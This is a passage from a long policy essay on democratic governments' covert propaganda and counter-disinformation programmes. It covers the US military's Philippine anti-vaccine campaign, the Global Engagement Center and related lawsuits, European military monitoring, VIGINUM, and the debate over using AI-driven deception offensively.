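The campaign's known reach was also modest. Its accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total. Even 50,000 real Filipino followers would have been fewer than one in 2,000 people in the Philippines, though posts can reach many people who don't follow the account.

Other evidence makes the danger hard to dismiss. Cho and colleagues found that unvaccinated people who heard a short prompt over the phone about the benefits of vaccination were about 15 percent more likely than a control group to say they would accept a vaccine. A short, frightening message could plausibly make people less willing to accept one. In *COVID-19 vaccination implementation in six lower- and middle-income countries*, participants from the Philippines and Kyrgyzstan recalled that distrust of particular brands had made it harder to use scarce supplies. The military had targeted both countries,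 but those participants didn't link the distrust to its posts.

The closest measured parallel comes from Pakistan. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination drive as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the story to attack vaccines in general. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children born before and after the news in districts with stronger and weaker support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent in the districts with stronger support relative to the others. Those percentages can't be assumed to apply to the Philippines, because the Taliban had a true story and local authority, and the military's fake Filipino accounts had neither. But the study does show that people will leave their children unvaccinated when someone they trust gives them a reason to.

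My best guess is that the campaign had a small effect in a country with bigger problems, but even a small effect could mean dozens of deaths. Covid had killed almost 67,000 Filipinos by 2024. If the campaign caused one in a thousand of those deaths, a figure chosen only for illustration, it killed about 67 people.

After the scandal in Pakistan, the White House promised in 2014 that the CIA would stop using vaccination programmes as cover. That promise didn't apply to the military, including its posts about vaccines. The Center for Global Development's *It's Time to Ban Intelligence Operations from Interfering in Public Health* calls for a broader prohibition. Even people who accept covert propaganda elsewhere could support one, since the people at risk are patients who have done nothing to justify being deceived.

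### How foreign propaganda returns home

Propaganda planted abroad reaches the home audience most simply when domestic outlets reprint it. The Church Committee found that the CIA had produced, subsidised or sponsored well over a thousand books by the end of 1967, about a quarter of them in English. The CIA also controlled two news services in Europe that had American subscribers, and more than thirty US newspapers took the larger one. During its 1970 propaganda campaign against Salvador Allende in Chile, CIA officers reported as one of the campaign's successes that The New York Times and The Washington Post had carried some of its material. In a 1967 instruction, the CIA had called such "fallout" in the US inevitable and therefore permissible.

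Covert propaganda that reached a democracy's own citizens wasn't always false. In 1965 the CIA arranged the publication of *The Penkovsky Papers*, supposedly the memoirs of a Soviet colonel who had spied for the West. According to The American Scholar's *War by Other Means*, Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, found that the agency falsified only the account of how the manuscript had reached the publisher. The book became a bestseller, and American readers learned a good deal from it that was true about Soviet intelligence.

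On shared platforms, propaganda aimed abroad can reach people at home without anyone reprinting it. About four million people of Filipino descent live in the US, and a public post in Tagalog is as easy to read in California as in Manila. Reuters found no evidence that the military had targeted Americans, but Americans with relatives in the Philippines could still have read the same claims about rat poison.

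Covert propaganda can also come back to the country that paid for it through contractors. In 2012 two USA Today journalists investigating the Pentagon's propaganda contractors found that someone had created websites and social media accounts in their names to discredit them. A part-owner of one of those contractors, Leonie Industries, admitted he was behind it and said he had acted on his own. This counts as domestic blowback even if no official ordered it, because the government had funded a business that specialised in influencing people, and one of its owners used similar methods on reporters investigating it.

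Officials have sometimes aimed covert propaganda at their own citizens. In the 1980s a State Department office tried to build American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, with help from Army psychological operations staff. Its consultants wrote newspaper articles that appeared under other people's names. In 1987 the government's auditors found that the office had engaged in "prohibited, covert propaganda".

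### Laws against propaganda at home

Congress has tried to keep propaganda meant for foreign audiences away from Americans since the early Cold War. The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorised the State Department to inform foreign audiences and required it to show the material to American reporters and members of Congress who asked. In 1972, after a senator showed a government film about Czechoslovakia on his television programme, Congress banned distribution of the material within the US, although journalists, scholars and legislators could still examine it. In 1985 Congress also barred the US Information Agency, which then ran most of this work, from spending money to influence American public opinion.

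Perversely, this wall kept Americans from easily checking what their government was openly telling everyone else. It also stopped a Minneapolis radio station from getting the Voice of America's Somali news, which the station wanted to offer local Somalis as an alternative to propaganda from al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group.

Congress relaxed the ban in 2012, and since July 2013 the State Department and the government's broadcasters have been allowed to give their material to Americans who ask for it. They still may not spend money to influence American opinion, although critics sometimes describe the change as legalising propaganda against Americans. The act has never been much of a safeguard against covert work, because it doesn't cover the CIA or the Pentagon.

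Two US laws restrict government propaganda aimed at Americans. A 1991 statute bars covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". Congress passed it after the Iran-Contra scandal, which included a publicity campaign about Nicaragua. A 2009 law bars the Defense Department from spending money on publicity or propaganda within the US unless Congress has specifically authorised it. That law followed reports that the Pentagon had coached retired officers who appeared on television as independent analysts.

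These laws still bar a command from buying adverts aimed at voters in Ohio, and platforms let advertisers exclude American users. The laws work much less well against posts that anyone can read, because the first law depends on what officials intend and the second on where the propaganda takes place. A campaign in Tagalog or Spanish can reach millions of American residents without anyone intending it to. In a 2003 plan for information operations that Rumsfeld approved, Pentagon officials wrote that Americans increasingly consumed messages meant for foreigners, and that news media would often repeat messages from psychological operations to much larger audiences.

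A stricter wall would probably not solve this unless it banned messages in every language that Americans speak. The 1948 approach of letting Americans see what their government tells foreigners fits the internet better, but it works only if the government admits that the material is its own. These laws deal with what Americans see, so none of them would have protected the Filipinos. The vaccine campaign could have obeyed every one and still frightened people out of taking a vaccine.

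### The operations nobody has exposed

All these cases have one thing in common, which is that someone found out.

| Operation | Began | Public learned | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA funding of students | Early 1950s | 1967 | Ramparts |
| Information Research Department | 1948 | 1978 | The Guardian |
| Office of Strategic Influence | Late 2001 | 2002 | The New York Times |
| Paid stories in Iraqi newspapers | 2005 | 2005 | Los Angeles Times |
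| French accounts in Africa | 2018 | 2020 | Facebook |
| Campaign against Chinese vaccines | 2020 | 2024 | Reuters |

The table would show recent operations being exposed sooner even if secrets lasted as long as they used to, because an operation that began in 2010 and will stay hidden for thirty years can't be in it yet. Secrets may not last as long now, and Facebook did spot the vaccine accounts within months.

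Operations that are still secret could make covert propaganda look more or less useful than the known cases do. Clumsy operations are easier to catch, so the secret ones may have been more skilful and perhaps more useful. The government also influences what becomes public. The Church Committee deleted whole chapters from its report at the agencies' request. A reviewer for the Internet Governance Project noted that even Rid's long history of disinformation lacks a full account of American campaigns, since it draws heavily on Stasi archives and interviews with veterans from Eastern Europe and the US. On the other hand, agencies like to take credit for their successes once the danger has passed, as former CIA officers have with Radio Free Europe. They have less reason to volunteer a case like Indonesia, where the details took 56 years to come out.

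So the record can't show how often covert propaganda succeeds or fails, but it does show what can go wrong. In these six cases, journalists or a platform told the public before any court, auditor or legislature did. A government planning another operation can't count on its own oversight to catch a bad one in time. It also can't assume that the next one will be exposed as these were, particularly if its contractors learned from the vaccine campaign to hide their accounts better.

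## Why have defensive programmes also provoked a backlash at home?

A democracy can anger its own citizens even if it avoids deception. Suppose the forged video of the frigate starts to spread in the democracy's ports. An official tracking it has to read the posts of citizens who shared it in anger. If she warns a social media company, the company may delete their posts along with the foreign ones. Those citizens can then accurately say that their government read their posts and that the posts disappeared soon afterwards.

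Careful analysts make fewer mistakes, but they will still flag some real users as fake, because real users vastly outnumber fake ones. Suppose a system scans a million posts, of which 1,000 come from a foreign operation. If it catches 900 of those and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest, it will flag almost 10,000 posts from real people, or about eleven in every twelve posts it flags.

Looking for telltale wording doesn't solve this problem. A staff guide from the Global Engagement Center (2025), the US State Department's former counter-propaganda office, told analysts that phrases such as "fascist Ukraine" would alert them to a Russian-engineered campaign. Such phrases are a reasonable starting point, but people also pick them up and use them sincerely.

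A government's warning to a company also carries more weight than anyone else's, because the government can regulate the company or take it to court. Americans call it "jawboning" when officials use informal pressure to get what they might not be able to order. Outsiders who can't see the messages have trouble telling a helpful tip from a threat.

### The Global Engagement Center

President Obama created the center in 2016 to counter the propaganda of Islamic State and similar groups, and Congress soon extended its work to foreign governments. By 2024 it had about 125 staff and a budget of $61 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Embattled State Department office skirted mandate in funding ‘censorship’ groups*. The law confined it to foreign propaganda, but most of its trouble came from outside organisations that it funded or promoted, which also had other customers and projects.

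One was the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rates news sites so that advertisers can avoid the ones it considers risky. It won $100,000 in a competition that the center funded in 2021. In December 2022 it named the ten American news sites it thought riskiest, and all ten were conservative or libertarian. The center had also listed NewsGuard, another rater of news sites, in an online directory of tools called Disinfo Cloud.

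Two of the ten sites, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, joined Texas in suing the State Department in December 2023. They argued that the government had helped build a system that deprived them of readers and advertising. NewsGuard said that none of its State Department money had paid for its ratings of American media. The outlets replied that this didn't matter, because the center had promoted the company as a whole. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, stresses that no court decided whether this argument was right. The judge did refuse to dismiss the case and, according to the Justice Department (2026), let the outlets start gathering evidence.

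Congress decided the center's future first. In a July 2024 letter, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) called the center's role "important" but warned that how it carried out that role risked censorship. Two months later, staff of the House Committee on Small Business (2024) accused the center of having "circumvented its strict international mandate", though they also wrote that much of its work was "reputable on its face". Congress didn't renew the center, and it closed on 23 December 2024.

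Its successor, the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office, lasted less than four months. *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X* (Uren, 2026) reports that Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025, saying it had been used to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". In September the department said it was dismantling what was left, according to *Prompted by NCLA's Suit, State Dep't Comes Clean and Ends Scheme* (New Civil Liberties Alliance, 2025), a press release from the outlets' lawyers.

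The lawsuit ended in April 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Until the end of January 2036, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Consent Decree* (2026) bars the State Department from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress, demonetise or fact-check Americans' lawful speech. The department may still use such tools internally against foreign threats and work on those threats with other governments. Anyone it funds to build such tools must make reasonable efforts to prevent their use on Americans' speech, for example by limiting where the tools operate. The outlets would have had a much weaker complaint if the center had put that condition in its grants from the beginning.

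### The board that never started

The Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board on 27 April 2022. Officials said it would coordinate the department's existing work and protect free speech, and would have no power over what anyone posted. But they hadn't published a charter or explained what the board would do, and its name made it sound as if it would govern the truth. Republicans compared it to Orwell's Ministry of Truth. Opponents also circulated old posts by its director, Nina Jankowicz, as proof of partisanship, and she received threats. The department paused the board after three weeks and abolished it in August, after its own advisers had found no need for it.

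The board removed no posts and monitored nobody, so the backlash was about what people feared it would do. A published charter might have reassured some of them. Others would probably have objected to any domestic security department working on disinformation, because it would have police powers over the people whose opinions it studied.

### Murthy v. Missouri

Missouri and Louisiana, along with people whose posts platforms had removed or restricted, sued the Biden administration in May 2022. They said the White House, health officials, the FBI and others had pressured platforms to suppress posts about Covid, the 2020 election and a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana largely agreed and barred much of the contact between officials and platforms. An appeals court narrowed the order and dropped the State Department from it for lack of evidence.

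In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned the order by six votes to three. To get a court order against future conduct, a plaintiff must show that the defendant will probably cause them harm, and the majority found that none of these plaintiffs had shown this. Platforms had their own reasons to remove posts. Facebook, for instance, expanded its rules on Covid misinformation before White House officials began writing to it, according to a passage from the ruling quoted in Techdirt's *Supreme Court Sees Through The Nonsense, Rejects Lower Courts’ Rulings*. The majority called many of the first judge's findings clearly erroneous, but it accepted that officials had played some part in some of the platforms' decisions. It didn't rule on whether the officials had violated the Constitution, though the three dissenters thought they plainly had.

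The parties settled in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from threatening five platforms with punishment unless they suppress protected speech. It lasts ten years, covers only the plaintiffs' own posts and contains no admission of wrongdoing. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is false.

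By then the government no longer disputed the plaintiffs' account. The decree opens with President Trump's statement that his predecessor had "trampled free speech rights", and two of the original plaintiffs had left the case to take jobs in the health department they were suing. Because the two sides agreed with each other, their settlement is poor evidence of what happened. The same caution applies to the settlement that the Justice Department (2026) announced in May in Berenson v. Biden, another suit over social media pressure.

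### What closed in 2025, and what came back

In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. CISA, which helps states protect their elections from hackers, put staff on leave. Arizona's secretary of state complained to the president that the state's election security adviser was among them (Fontes, 2025). CISA also stopped funding a centre through which local election officials shared warnings. In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to shrink the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its work to other offices.

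These cuts went well beyond the practice that had caused the most anger, which was CISA's forwarding of complaints about false election posts to platforms. CISA did this in 2020 but had already stopped by the 2022 midterms.

The dispute was still going on in late 2026. DiResta (2026) reports in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* that on 21 August Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, published documents that Rogers said showed the Global Engagement Center taking part in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The supposed proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers who tracked false claims about voting. DiResta notes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that five days after the row over the documents, a State Department contractor advertised for people to analyse foreign propaganda and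 map networks of fake accounts, so the department seems to want to regain some of the skills it lost.

### Soldiers who read civilians' posts

Britain set up its Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019 and expanded its work during the pandemic. In January 2023 the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch published files showing that government units had recorded criticism of Covid policy by journalists, academics and David Davis, a Conservative MP who had questioned the modelling behind lockdowns. Ministers replied that the unit studied themes rather than individuals and never referred journalists' or politicians' posts to platforms. That rule did not cover anyone else, though other people were less able to defend themselves.

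The British army's 77th Brigade, which specialises in information warfare, also helped, as the head of the armed forces said at a televised briefing in April 2020. The argument is about whose posts it read. A former member told Big Brother Watch that the brigade had monitored ordinary, frightened people in Britain, while the Ministry of Defence insisted that it didn't target them. Both could be right, since soldiers searching for a false story will read the posts of whoever is repeating it.

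The government kept the unit and renamed it the National Security Online Information Team in 2023. During the riots of August 2024, the team drew TikTok's attention to posts that accused the police of treating white rioters more harshly than others. Some false stories had fed the riots, but whether the police are fair is a political question. The public learned of the team's messages only because a US congressional committee published them a year later.

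In Canada, the command that runs military operations drew up a plan in April 2020 to discourage civil disobedience and reinforce the government's messages about Covid, using methods from the war in Afghanistan. General Jonathan Vance, the chief of the defence staff, stopped it within weeks. A retired general who investigated found that the planners hadn't thought they needed approval from higher up. Another military team, sent to help with care homes in Ontario, collected social media posts, including some about Black Lives Matter. Canadians learned most of this from the Ottawa Citizen in September 2021. Reservists training in Nova Scotia also forged a letter from the provincial government about wolves on the loose, and residents believed it when it got out.

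The Dutch army founded its Land Information Manoeuvre Centre in March 2020 to study how the pandemic was affecting society. That November the newspaper NRC revealed that the centre had gathered information about Dutch citizens and protest groups, and the defence minister halted the work within weeks. In 2023 an independent committee concluded that the centre had lacked a legal basis for gathering this information. Much of the material was public, but European privacy law still requires an organisation to have a legal basis for compiling files on what named people post.

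All three countries used soldiers because soldiers had the skills and the pandemic was an emergency. But military analysts learn to look for an adversary, and most people who disagree with the government at home are citizens exercising their rights.

### What the critics get right

Critics of these programmes have a reasonable case, although they exaggerate some of their claims. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned Facebook about a possible Russian operation concerning the Biden family. When the New York Post published its story about Hunter Biden's laptop, Facebook reduced the story's reach while it waited for fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, wrote to Congress in August 2024 that the story wasn't Russian disinformation and that Facebook shouldn't have demoted it. The FBI's warning was enough, without any order to censor, to make Facebook hold back an American newspaper's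 story in the last weeks of a campaign.

Smaller exchanges raise the same worry. In October 2020 an elected official complained that a tweet exaggerated problems with voting machines, while granting that old machines "do have issues". CISA asked whether Twitter had taken the tweet down, and it had, according to RealClearInvestigations' *How the Federal Private Speech Police Operated in Election 2020* (2023). The tweet no longer exists, so nobody can check how misleading it was. But a government agency shouldn't follow up on whether a citizen's exaggeration is still online.

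Mistaken labels can also affect many people at once. In 2021 DFRLab, which received some of its funding from the Global Engagement Center, sent Twitter a list of about 40,000 accounts that it suspected of inauthentic behaviour linked to Hindu nationalism. Some belonged to real Americans. One of them, an immigrant from Cuba, told Twitter Files' *New Knowledge, the Global Engagement Center, and State-Sponsored Blacklists* that the practice was "un-American". DFRLab's director answered that its grants from the center had "an exclusively international focus", which may be true but would do little to reassure people on the list.

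### What the defenders get right

Defenders say that critics have misdescribed most of this work. DiResta, who helped to run the Election Integrity Partnership and so has a stake in the argument, says the Global Engagement Center sent it 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers passed nine of the tips to platforms, which ignored some of what the partnership sent. These numbers are small for an alleged censorship operation, and anyone can check them against the published documents. Jankowicz, in *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz*, likewise accuses the journalists behind the Twitter Files, a series based on Twitter's internal emails, of selecting data to fit a false story.

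The punishment also fell on the wrong office. The most serious complaints in *Murthy* concerned the White House, the FBI and health officials. The appeals court found no good reason to restrain the State Department, yet its office was the one that was closed.

It is harder to say how much protection was lost when the Global Engagement Center closed. FDD cites Niger, where Russian influence operations that began by 2020 helped to turn opinion against the United States, which later lost a $280 million base there. But the center was open throughout that campaign, so while the case is good evidence of the threat, it gives no sign that the center could stop it.

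The loss of independent researchers is easier to see. Between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations, including the one linked to the Pentagon, before political pressure helped end its work. In 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, around 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. It gave few details, and according to DiResta some politicians were soon talking as if all 200,000 had been stirring up opposition to data centres. Outside researchers with access to the data could have quickly corrected that claim. Without that check, a government can dismiss its critics as foreign puppets, as opponents of the Global Engagement Center feared.

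### Designs that lasted

In July 2021, France created VIGINUM, an agency against foreign digital interference, within the defence and security secretariat under the prime minister. A decree directs it to look for campaigns that meet four conditions: they involve a foreign state or other foreign body, their content is plainly false or misleading, they are spread deliberately and on a massive scale by artificial or automated means, and they threaten the nation's fundamental interests. A false post by a French citizen does not meet all four.

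VIGINUM's analysts still have to read French people's posts to find such campaigns. A second decree, from December 2021, therefore limits what they may collect from public pages and how long they may keep it, and bans facial recognition. An ethics and scientific committee, chaired by a member of France's highest administrative court, oversees the work. VIGINUM can't order a platform to remove anything, but it publishes technical reports, such as one from May 2025 that examined 77 operations by Storm-1516, the group behind the Talarico video. Anyone who thinks VIGINUM has mistaken a real citizen's account for a Russian one can check the published evidence and dispute the finding.

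| Body | Foreign remit only? | Publishes evidence? | Role in removals | Independent review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center | Yes, but its grantees also rated US media | Some | Sent tips to researchers | Government auditors | Closed 2024 |
| Disinformation Governance Board | No | Never began | None planned | None | Closed 2022 |
| Counter Disinformation Unit | No | Very little | Flags posts to platforms | None dedicated to it | Renamed 2023 |
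| Land Information Manoeuvre Centre | No | No | None known | Only after exposure | Halted 2020 |
| VIGINUM | Yes | Regularly | No power to order them | Ethics committee | Still publishing in 2025 |

The British unit doesn't fit the pattern. It has survived with almost none of VIGINUM's safeguards, while the Global Engagement Center closed even though its legal remit was foreign. Party politics explains much of the difference. British governments of both main parties found their unit useful, whereas in the US one party came to see the center as a political tool of the other, and then won an election. Survival also doesn't show that a programme is well designed, since a secretive body may last because few people know what it does.

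Still, the safeguards address the specific complaints. A legal remit has to bind grantees too, or the work will drift into domestic media as it did in Washington. Publishing the evidence lets wrongly labelled people defend themselves. If a body does contact platforms, it could publish a log of what it sent. Such a log would have made the argument over the 15 tips much shorter. These safeguards wouldn't satisfy someone who believes governments shouldn't study false claims at all, but most of the congressional critics didn't argue that.

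VIGINUM has had less political trouble so far because it has worked only under President Emmanuel Macron. France elects a new president in 2027, and the agency could then answer to someone whose supporters believe it has treated their opinions as Russian propaganda.

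## Does restraint put democracies at a disadvantage?

VIGINUM can document Storm-1516's operations in detail, but it can't make the Russians stop. Some people, frustrated with this kind of defence, argue that democracies should attack.

The case for responding in kind requires four claims to be at least roughly true: rivals gain from deceiving people with AI, defence cannot keep pace, responding in kind deters the rival or at least reaches its public, and safeguards can contain the harm.

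### What the advocates of offence want

In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke complains that the United States underuses AI for attack. He is a non-resident fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, an AI analytics firm. He thinks commentators worry too much about a message's content and too little about its audience and timing. He wants AI agents to map which sites and accounts matter in a target country, read what they publish, and suggest a time and place for each message, with people checking the work. This work is largely analytics, so he may have a commercial interest in governments agreeing with him.

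Yayboke writes that the US "does not have to play fair" with foreign targets, but also that it can win "without stooping to their level". He doesn't say whether US messages must be true or must name their sponsor, so both sides of the argument over copying could quote him.

Kallioniemi (2025) wants the West to "stop playing defence". In *Beyond Defence*, written for the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian think tank, he proposes that small digital teams use satire, memes and existing local grievances to weaken the Russian and Chinese governments' control over what their citizens hear. Everything the teams publish would have to be true and verifiable, because democracies would lose credibility if they invented stories. He also wants legal oversight, and independent "red teams" to work out in advance how an operation could go wrong. He doesn't say that every message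 must be signed, but nearly all of his proposals are compatible with rejecting fake personas and false stories.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, who work with the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, go further in *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026). The Centre's publications don't represent NATO's views. They see AI models without safeguards as an opportunity for Western governments as well as a danger, and they warn that a purely defensive posture "cedes initiative". But their examples of legitimate offence include counter-messaging and damaging an opponent's propaganda infrastructure, neither of which requires lying. Most of what these writers say supports taking the initiative, which doesn't by itself justify deception.

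### Do rivals gain from deceiving people with AI?

States that use AI in influence operations without restraint certainly produce more content, but it is unclear whether they persuade more people. Lahmann and colleagues reviewed research on the harm done by influence campaigns, with and without AI, and found the evidence inconclusive and contested.

A campaign might do damage without persuading many people. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence emerged of a months-long campaign to boost a pro-Russian candidate. Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed. But the court threw out votes Romanians had already cast, and voters on both sides had reason to feel cheated. Much of that damage came from the annulment, which may still have been the right decision.

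Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, thinks overreaction is one of the most insidious dangers of a successful campaign. The American Scholar cites his example of a crude Facebook advert from Russia's Internet Research Agency. Few people knew of the advert until The New York Times ran a front-page story about it.

Under the precautionary principle, a government can act before harm is proven. Lahmann and colleagues accept that this principle could justify some AI countermeasures, if they have a basis in law and are strictly proportionate. But precaution also counts against a democracy's own deception, whose harms are just as hard to predict. And even if Russia gained a great deal from fake people in Bucharest or Texas, a democracy might gain very little from them in Moscow, where the state controls most of the media.

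### Can defence keep pace?

Attackers do seem to have a resource advantage. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia argue that building a disinformation system now takes fewer resources than defending against one, because software can vary its personas and adapt to countermeasures faster than people can respond. Kallioniemi adds that Russia vastly outspends Europe, citing a Ukrainian government estimate that Russia spent more than $1.5 billion on propaganda in 2023. The European Media and Information Fund gave €5.7 million to projects against disinformation in 2022, less than a third of what applicants had requested.

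That comparison exaggerates the gap. The Russian figure includes state broadcasters such as RT, while the European one covers a single fund and leaves out broadcasters such as Deutsche Welle. The estimate also comes from a government at war with Russia. The gap is probably still large, which is a reason to spend more on defence and on honest broadcasting.

Defence has sometimes worked. In March 2022 a deepfake showed President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) recounts that his office had warned people before the war to expect something like it and disowned the video immediately. But the fisherman whose name appears on a fake account can't reach a whole country within minutes, as a president can.

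Iran's jokes are a better example of defence falling short. Brandt points out that sanctions, exposure and labels for AI content are meant for hidden or deceptive material, so they don't help against a joke that an embassy publishes under its own name. An angry reply could make Washington look intimidated by a joke. Lying wouldn't help either, because a false story about Iran wouldn't make the joke less funny.

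Using weak defences to justify deception has a more basic problem. Inventing a fake harbour pilot in a rival's ports doesn't remove any fake fishermen from a democracy's own, whereas attacking the operation behind those fishermen might. ISD's *No Time to Lose* suggests that offensive capabilities may be necessary, and cites actions by the first Trump administration and the Biden administration against Russian threats to American elections. The best-known example, Cyber Command's reported attack on the Internet Research Agency, worked for only a few days, but it didn't deceive any member of the public.

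### Would retaliation deter anyone?

For *Government Use of Deepfakes* (2024), Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian asked six people with experience in defence, intelligence, technology or policy about five invented crises. All six wanted governments to use deepfakes only in limited settings. But a retired general from outside the US thought tit-for-tat use might be acceptable, and a technology executive favoured a "no first use" policy, under which a democracy would never use deepfakes first but could answer a hostile one with a flood of its own.

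A threat can deter only if its target knows who is behind it, and covert operations are designed to hide that. If the democracy keeps its role secret, the rival may blame domestic opponents, but hinting at that role begins to expose the democracy.

The rival also has to believe that the attacks will end if it changes its behavior. Brandt raises this difficulty about sanctions and cyber operations, since Russia and China would have to be convinced that the pressure would stop once they gave up manipulating information. Convincing them would be even harder with a network of fake people, because a government that denies having the personas can't publicly withdraw them the way it can lift a sanction.

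Byman and colleagues worry that retaliating with large numbers of fakes would poison the internet for billions of ordinary users. A former White House lawyer they interviewed preferred to warn the public early about a Russian deepfake and use cyber tools against the people spreading it.

### Getting past the censor

Retaliatory influence operations can't hurt a government much if its citizens never see them. Kallioniemi himself says censorship makes offensive operations against Russia and China "exceptionally difficult", because the authorities block foreign material, remove it or drown it out. Yayboke agrees that such operations are hard but says they're not impossible.

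Kallioniemi's best example of success is a film about "Putin's Palace" by the Anti-Corruption Foundation of Alexei Navalny, the late Russian opposition leader. It drew more than 120 million views and forced the Kremlin to respond. The audience was huge even if many viewers were outside Russia or watched more than once. But the film doesn't support using deception, because well-known Russians made it under their own names and showed their evidence. It was released on YouTube in January 2021, before the war brought much tighter restrictions.

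Fake people would have to get past the same censor, and they could endanger real critics. Kallioniemi thinks authoritarian governments fear internal dissent most, because local journalists, artists and defectors have a credibility that foreign governments lack. If a foreign government is caught faking such people, the regime can more easily dismiss the real ones as foreign inventions. The Cipher Brief's *Information Is the Most Important Tool in the New War for Truth* also argues that democracies should address oppressed populations, but transparently and mainly through their own citizens rather than their governments.

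Another idea is to mislead the regime itself. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* cites an argument by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace that autocracies are also vulnerable, because their rulers lack honest feedback and may come to rely on AI systems whose data reflect the regime's own prejudices. An opponent could feed these systems more bad information. This would avoid the problem of reaching the public, but making a nuclear-armed government more deluded seems very dangerous.

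### Can safeguards contain the harm?

Yayboke proposes several safeguards. The US should never use AI influence tools at home, its content should never encourage harm to civilians, and people should control the process at several points. AI could also simulate thousands of possible outcomes before an operation starts.

The domestic rule is the hardest to keep. The Cipher Brief's *Lawfare and Information Operations* recommends that democracies shield their own citizens as far as a networked world allows. A retired American officer told Byman and colleagues that producing a deepfake for only one audience is very difficult, adding, "You can't control it." Making the deepfake in a foreign language offers little protection now that software can translate or subtitle a video automatically. Even a fake about crime in a distant country could change where Americans go on holiday or what they think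 about immigration.

A rule against harming civilians would have forbidden the campaign against Chinese vaccines. But commanders ignored diplomats' objections to that campaign, so someone would have needed the power to enforce the rule.

Simulations are hard to test because researchers have hardly ever measured how a real campaign changed what a foreign public believes. A simulation could generate thousands of outcomes that are all wrong in the same way. These safeguards are worth having for honest operations too. They would prevent some of the harm from deception, but a government couldn't rely on them to contain it.

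### The case for restraint

Rid's claim that it is "impossible to excel at disinformation and at democracy at the same time" is the boldest on this side, but taken literally it is too strong. Britain fooled German intelligence in 1943, and its voters were still able to remove their prime minister in an election two years later.

The claim is more convincing when applied to institutions. Rid describes disinformation campaigns as the methodical work of large bureaucracies. A bureaucracy that deceives whole publics year after year has to keep secrets from journalists and legislators, whom a democracy relies on to find out what its government is doing.

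Rid's history also offers a rough test of what happens when only one side holds back. By the mid-1960s, he says, the KGB, the Soviet security service, was running 350 to 400 disinformation operations a year, while American intelligence had almost completely given up such work. The West still won the Cold War, though it also had richer economies and many other advantages. The American Scholar's reviewer suspects that the American retreat was less complete than Rid claims, and the CIA's propaganda campaign in Chile in 1970 supports this. At most, the episode suggests that a democracy can survive an opponent that lies much more than it does.

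Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, makes a more practical case. She wants the US to avoid covert campaigns aimed at public debate anywhere in the world. She argues that Americans aren't good at them, that they weaken the belief in objective truth on which democracy depends, and that their exposure will probably harm the US more than the campaigns help it.

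The known cases mostly support Brandt's claim about performance. The American and French fake accounts that outsiders exposed had small audiences, but a more skilful operation may still be secret. Brandt may know of such operations, though her centre's job was to study foreign campaigns, not American ones. Most of the authoritarian campaigns that investigators exposed in 2025 and 2026 also drew few readers, so poor results may have more to do with the method than with who uses it.

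Her argument about truth is the hardest to test, and nobody has measured whether learning about a government's lies abroad makes people doubt that truth exists. Radio Free Europe kept its audience after Americans learned that the CIA had paid for it, so exposure doesn't always destroy trust. A narrower version is easier to defend. A Filipino who learns about the vaccine campaign has good reason to distrust American health advice, whatever they think about objective truth.

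### The chance that something gets out

Brandt treats exposure as certain, which may be nearly right for a long programme even if it is wrong for a single operation. Suppose, for illustration, that each operation has a 10 percent chance of exposure, independent of the others. The chance that ten operations all stay secret is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so there is a 65 percent chance that at least one becomes public. With twenty operations, that rises to 88 percent.

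The 10 percent is invented, and real operations aren't independent. The seven American news sites, for instance, shared page code, so finding one helped expose the others. Operations that share methods like this tend to be exposed together or not at all, which lowers the chance of any exposure below 65 percent but makes the scandal bigger if it happens.

The risk also continues after an operation ends. Byman and colleagues note that better detectors could expose today's deepfakes years from now, and that secret American operations regularly leak. AI adds to the risk by making operations cheap, which tempts officials to run more of them.

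### How known fakes help liars

Deepfakes make it easier to dismiss real recordings. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. As the Carnegie Endowment (2019) explains, people who know about deepfakes become more sceptical of video in general, so someone caught misbehaving on camera can more plausibly claim the footage is fake.

Suppose a democracy releases a fake recording of a rival's admiral, made with a cloned voice, and a journalist exposes it a month later. The next year, the democracy's navy films the rival's ships dumping waste off a port. To discredit the real footage, the rival only has to remind the townspeople of the fake recording.

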